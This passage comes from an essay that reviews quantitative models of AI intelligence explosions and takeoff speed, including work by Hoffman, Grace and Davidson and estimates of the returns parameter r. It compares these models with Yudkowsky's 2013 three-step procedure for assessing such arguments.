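Hoffman himself added trade. In his model, an AI project can improve its software directly or earn money to buy hardware. It tries to maximise S^α·H^β, where S is software, H is hardware, and α and β measure how much each matters. Its best policy is to spend a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software, which is half when the two matter equally. If intelligence equals S^α·H^β, it grows exponentially when α + β is 1 and more slowly when the sum is smaller. When the sum is larger, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

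The model bears on the dispute over whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. A project that gains most from private software improvements behaves much like Yudkowsky's self-improving AI, while one that depends on hardware it buys remains tied to the wider economy. Hoffman also compared Bostrom's assumptions with some history. In many industries, costs fall as cumulative production rises, and production doubles faster than costs halve. This suggests steady progress partly reflects growing effort, so he judged the historical case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous.

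His text cites Grace's 2013 study and Bostrom, but does not mention Yudkowsky's report. Its only documented connection to the proposal is therefore through Grace, whose data he used to support the assumption that improving hardware or software alone brings diminishing returns. He did part of what Step One requires by writing out Bostrom's argument as growth curves and comparing an assumption with history. But he did not establish which curves Bostrom thought were ruled out, or derive Bostrom's prediction from the remaining ones.

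Sebastian Benthall's 2017 paper on recalcitrance is also a reply to Bostrom. Benthall models an AI as a Bayesian reasoner and argues that self-modification can improve its predictions only up to a point, after which it needs more data. This makes one disputed assumption in Bostrom's argument precise, which is a useful part of Step One. However, Benthall bases his argument for a limit on the nature of prediction and doesn't test a range of growth curves against past observations.

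### Grace's later work at AI Impacts

Grace went on to run AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. Its *Trends in algorithmic progress* reproduces figures from her 2013 study, an indirect but documented link to the proposal.

Katja Grace's method also resembles part of Yudkowsky's. She explained it to Daniel Filan in 2021, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. AI Impacts took questions that were too hard to answer directly, such as whether there would be an intelligence explosion, and divided them into smaller ones until it reached some that historical evidence could answer. One of these was whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's. She preferred such questions because people who distrust her overall judgement can still use a new fact about cotton gins.

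Some of this work tests informal arguments against history. For example, Grace pointed out that chess programs took roughly fifty years to go from about amateur level to superhuman. This was a reply to the common claim that AI passes quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that narrow skills already show this pattern. A modeller could use the chess record as an observation in the second operation, although chess might not be typical.

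AI Impacts also published a list of arguments and counterarguments about sudden progress around human-level AI. The list somewhat resembles the table in Step Two, but its arguments are verbal and aren't connected by a shared set of growth curves. Grace also distinguished this kind of sudden jump from an intelligence explosion.

### Why so little followed

A search for work published up to 2026 found no completed Step One for a named speaker and no Step Two table. Examples of either may exist, particularly since MIRI's mailing list was private. Recent mathematical work has mostly used a different approach. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for example, Ord starts from possible kinds of growth and asks what produces them, without reconstructing any person's position.

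Shortly before it released Yudkowsky's report, MIRI had given reasons to expect slow progress. It explained in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI 2013) why most of its research budget would go to mathematics. Few people had the knowledge and analytic ability for strategic research on AI, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up much of the earlier thinking. Academics also tended to ignore such research because it crossed disciplines, was speculative, and relied on assumptions they might not share. A mathematical result was easier to judge on its own. When MIRI posted a draft of one, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

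These reasons explain why strategic research in general was difficult, but they don't establish why researchers neglected this proposal. They do show that MIRI had other priorities from the start. Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March 2013 on intelligence explosion microeconomics but was already drafting an explanation of a mathematical problem about self-modifying systems.

Other explanations are conjecture. The report's style may have put academics off. One commenter said most of it read like a blog post, and another thought a competent technical writer could turn it into a journal submission within a week. The long list of qualifications and the private mailing list may have discouraged people who would have tried something small. Bostrom's book may also have drawn attention away from the proposal, since it offered newcomers a simpler formula and MIRI planned to use it to recruit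 strategic researchers.

A lack of interested students is a less convincing explanation. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that many graduate students were asking MIRI for research topics, and he named three people whose theses were influenced by conversations with MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One thesis was about shaping the far future, one about moral enhancement, and one, still in early planning, about universal measures of intelligence. The last could have helped with the problem of scale, but none was about returns on cognitive reinvestment.

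## How compute-centric takeoff models compare with the three steps

Detailed mathematical models of takeoff appeared ten years after Yudkowsky's report, but they came mainly from economics and forecasts of computing power. Tom Davidson published the central one in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and has since revised parts of it with several co-authors.

### Davidson's 2023 model

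Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He admitted that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50%, AI might already have transformed the economy.

Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten. He assumed that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods. His median estimate was 10³⁶ operations, and better algorithms only reduce the physical computation needed.

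His best guess was that training AI able to do every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. Evidence from biology and machine learning constrains this figure only weakly, and he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

Developers can close the gap with better algorithms, cheaper computation and more spending. In a toy model where people do all the work, effective compute roughly triples each year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. The full model first adds obstacles to investment, which lengthen takeoff to about twelve years. It then adds AI that does a growing share of the research, which shortens takeoff to about five.

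Finally, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis, drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and collecting the results. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median is lower than five years partly because the gap cannot be very large in runs where human-level AI is easy to build. The analysis also allows for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

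Davidson then adjusted these results by eye, because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in training and deployment. His median stayed at three years, but his 10th-to-90th percentile range widened to 0.3–20 years. The median also depends on the version of the model, and the model's web page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives 3.6 years.

Later work has revised parts of the model. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill gave more attention to feedback through hardware in *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025). Two other papers from 2025 cover only software and start from the moment when AI can do all AI research.

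### When does software progress speed up?

The first of these is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. It begins with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, algorithms are twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two such AIs. Suppose each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. If the number of papers triples each time instead, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

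The general version comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which new ideas get harder to find. If S is the level of software and R is the amount of research, then

S′/S = c·R^λ·S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and the growth rate S′/S is proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

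Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. With β = 1, the ratio is 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.15 at r = 0.8. But r = 1.2 with β = 1 requires λ = 1.2, which is above the usual limit. The median values in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) give a much milder speed-up at r = 1.2, with a ratio of about 0.97. The tenth doubling then takes about 73% as long as the first, compared with 29% at a ratio of 0.87.

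Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. When λ = 1, for example, the equation implies that S^β grows in proportion to cumulative research, so doubling the research doubles software efficiency 1/β times.

The parameter r differs from Yudkowsky's k. Growth is exponential at any constant k above 1, but r only has to reach 1. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, whereas software keeps improving when r is below 1, though at a falling percentage rate. Eth and Davidson call this case a "fizzle". In Yudkowsky's fizzle, the AI gains almost nothing from improving itself, but progress in theirs can still be dramatic. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which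 Eth and Davidson thought might be similar to the overall pace of AI progress at the time.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson relied mostly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Unlike Grace's headline results, these figures relate efficiency gains to research effort.

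Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where hardware stops growing, so progress might or might not accelerate in that case.

Davidson and Houlden started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it five times:

| What the estimate takes into account | r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
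| Efficient training also allows more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to optimise for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The second row doubles r as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the other adjustments in proportion, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, on the border, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is more informative than the median.

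To set the model's starting speed, they imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They put the limit of software between 6 and 16 factors of ten above its starting level. As software approaches that limit, r falls steadily to zero, so even an explosion that starts with r well above 1 eventually slows down.

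With computing power held constant, they found a roughly 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress is the amount AI has recently made per year from software and hardware together.

The limits are the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden estimated them partly by asking people how much more efficient software could become than a human brain. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much wider than the simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

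An observed speed-up at an AI company would not be enough to determine r either. In this model, an eightfold speed-up cuts the software doubling time from three months to about eleven days whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The two cases differ only in later doublings. To estimate r from those, researchers would also need to know how much human work, AI work and computing power went into each one.

### Would a lack of computing power stop an explosion?

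AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that research input is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power, which means an elasticity of substitution of 1. A hundred times as much labour then gives ten times as much research input, even with no new chips. If the elasticity is lower, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing unless computing power grows too. The model would then have a ceiling unrelated to the limits of software.

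According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden expect it to continue through at least several tenfold improvements.

Davidson and Houlden cite several estimates of the initial speed-up that try to allow for scarce computing power. Five AI researchers guessed how much faster overall progress would be with the AI workers described above, and their average answer implied about 10 times faster software progress. When the same researchers estimated the sources of speed-up separately, the total came to 28 times. Another survey, for the forecast *AI 2027*, asked how much a tenfold cut in computing power would slow researchers down. Respondents answered 40%, which implies a speed-up of about 21 times under some further assumptions. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives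 a speed-up of 15 times. These figures are informed guesses about conditions nobody has worked under.

Historical data cannot easily settle the question, because computing power and the number of researchers grew together. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who had written about takeoff, commissioned a more direct test with chess programs. If better algorithms depend on bigger hardware, a modern program should have less of an advantage on old hardware. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's 2023 work, compares a 1998 version of Fritz with a 2021 version of Stockfish. Stockfish led by about 1,000 rating points with the smaller amount of computation and by about 800 with a hundred times as much, which suggests that the newer algorithm did not need the newer hardware. But Stockfish could match Fritz with a hundredth of the computation at the smaller scale and about a five-hundredth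 at the larger one, which suggests the opposite.

A better argument against a severe bottleneck is that growth in the supply of computation has not let researchers run more of the most informative experiments. These experiments are nearly as large as the training of a leading system, and the computation needed for that training has grown along with the supply. Researchers would therefore lose less than it seems if the supply stopped growing. However, AI workers might quickly use up the improvements that take little computation to find, and then depend on the large experiments.

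In 2023, Davidson first put the chance of a software-only explosion at 85%, then lowered it to 70% to account for experiments and to 65% because algorithms might depend on larger hardware. He also cut its likely extent from about five orders of magnitude to two or three. These adjustments are modest for an objection that could remove most of the effect. A sceptic who assumed a low elasticity would reach a very different answer from the same history.

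### The models against Yudkowsky's procedure

All of these models follow Yudkowsky's three steps to some extent. They express growth curves as equations, quantify historical observations, and list their other assumptions. The estimates of r are a particularly good example of the second step, since they show which values fit the historical record of algorithms and researchers.

Davidson and his co-authors model what they themselves think likely, whereas Step One reconstructs the position of a particular person or school. A small exception is a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* that addresses Yudkowsky's argument that gains in intelligence did not become much harder to achieve during human evolution. Brain size roughly quadrupled over that period. Davidson supposed that the brain's "software" also improved fourfold, and took "not much harder" to mean less than twice as hard. In his model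 the required effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/r), which is less than 2 only if r is greater than 2.

This is a small example of Step One, with a verbal claim, an equation, and a set of values that the claim rules out. But Davidson supplied both numbers himself, and a slightly looser reading changes the result. If the effort tripled, r would only need to exceed about 1.3. He did not find the underlying argument persuasive anyway, because the growing importance of culture may have strengthened selection for intelligence.

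No model in this group completes Step Two. Davidson and Houlden compare their conclusions with other people's on a common scale of speed, but they don't compare the assumptions behind them. For *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast that it would take eight months to get from AI that outperforms human programmers to a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert this to six years of progress in eight months, and they give about a 20% probability to an explosion faster than that. They also note that Bostrom thought a transition within days or weeks plausible. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a different method from Davidson and Houlden, estimating how long people would need without AI and then how much AI would speed them up.

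Readers can test rival assumptions in the online versions of the models, for example by entering a low r if they are sceptical of an explosion, or a high r and distant limits if they expect one. The software models follow a single developer, so they still leave out Hanson's many projects.

The models come closest to Step Three in their use of sampling and sensitivity tests. Davidson and Houlden tested two variants, one in which each new system takes time to train and one in which AI takes over research gradually, and their broad conclusion held in both. However, they chose the probability distributions by judgement, whereas Yudkowsky proposed starting from a prior and updating it on the observations. Epoch's range for image recognition comes from a statistical analysis, but the final range for r simply runs from a third of the median to three times the median.

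These models also cover a narrow range of growth patterns. In every version, growth depends on a power of the current level of software, so faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a finite date unless the modeller adds a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a counterexample in which ability A grows at the rate A·log(A), eventually outpacing every exponential but staying finite at every date. Toby Ord suggests this might happen if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn from one another. He considers it a narrow possibility, but a model restricted to powers excludes it.

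Ord also objects that doubling an AI's efficiency only adds more workers of the same quality, which would be a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion. Sandberg found the same gap in Solomonoff's equations. Davidson and Houlden try to fill it by converting each gain in ability into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. The conversion is speculative, and the doubling in the second row of their table comes from it.

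### Yudkowsky's objection to forecasts from compute

Davidson's model extends Ajeya Cotra's earlier Bio Anchors framework, which used biological quantities such as the brain's computing power to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. Yudkowsky criticized that framework in a December 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". His main objection was that brains and machines use computation differently, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to what the first human-level AI will need, and a new method could change that requirement enormously. His 2013 report had already described one such failure, Moravec's forecast from the brain's processing speed.

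Davidson's framework is open to the same objection because it assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging existing methods. He acknowledged that the first algorithm to achieve something new often needs far less computation than any earlier algorithm would have, whereas his model assumes that computing requirements fall gradually. He wrote that a better account of such progress might imply that 10³⁶ operations would not have been enough with 2020 algorithms.

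Davidson replies partly that a large jump is unlikely. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he gave about a 6% chance to a jump near the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He also argued that takeoff could be very fast without any jump, because effective compute may grow quickly enough by itself. That answers the claim that only a sudden discovery could produce a fast takeoff, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's complaint about the 10³⁶. The later papers share this weakness. Davidson and Houlden leave out both radical new methods and the possibility that current ones stop working, and say that they therefore underestimate the chance of extreme results in both directions.

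### Did the models descend from the proposal?

In his summary of the research, Davidson calls the *Takeoff speeds report* "one possible quantitative framework" for Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He says that it turns Yudkowsky's qualitative claims into quantitative ones with evidence on research returns and on how intelligence scales with computation. The report also cites and links to Yudkowsky's paper where it discusses human evolution, which it uses to estimate r. Davidson thanks Shulman for introducing many of the core ideas and lists Yudkowsky among more than twenty people who gave feedback, though these acknowledgements alone would prove little.

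Grace's study provides a second link. Davidson used her finding that software often contributed about as much as hardware to estimate r, by a method he called "extremely hacky". He assumed that research on the two had grown at the same rate, which gave an r of about 7, then cut this to about 2 to allow for growing hardware and other problems. Eth and Davidson also cite Grace's study, but not Yudkowsky's report.

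So Yudkowsky's report influenced Davidson's work, and Davidson saw the two as connected. There is weaker evidence that the three Steps themselves influenced it. According to the model's web page, its design draws on Bio Anchors and economic models of automation, and Davidson could have taken explicit equations, calibration and random sampling from either source without reading Section 4. These models mostly lack the parts of the procedure that are more distinctive of Yudkowsky, which are reconstructing each side's position and putting the rival positions into one table.
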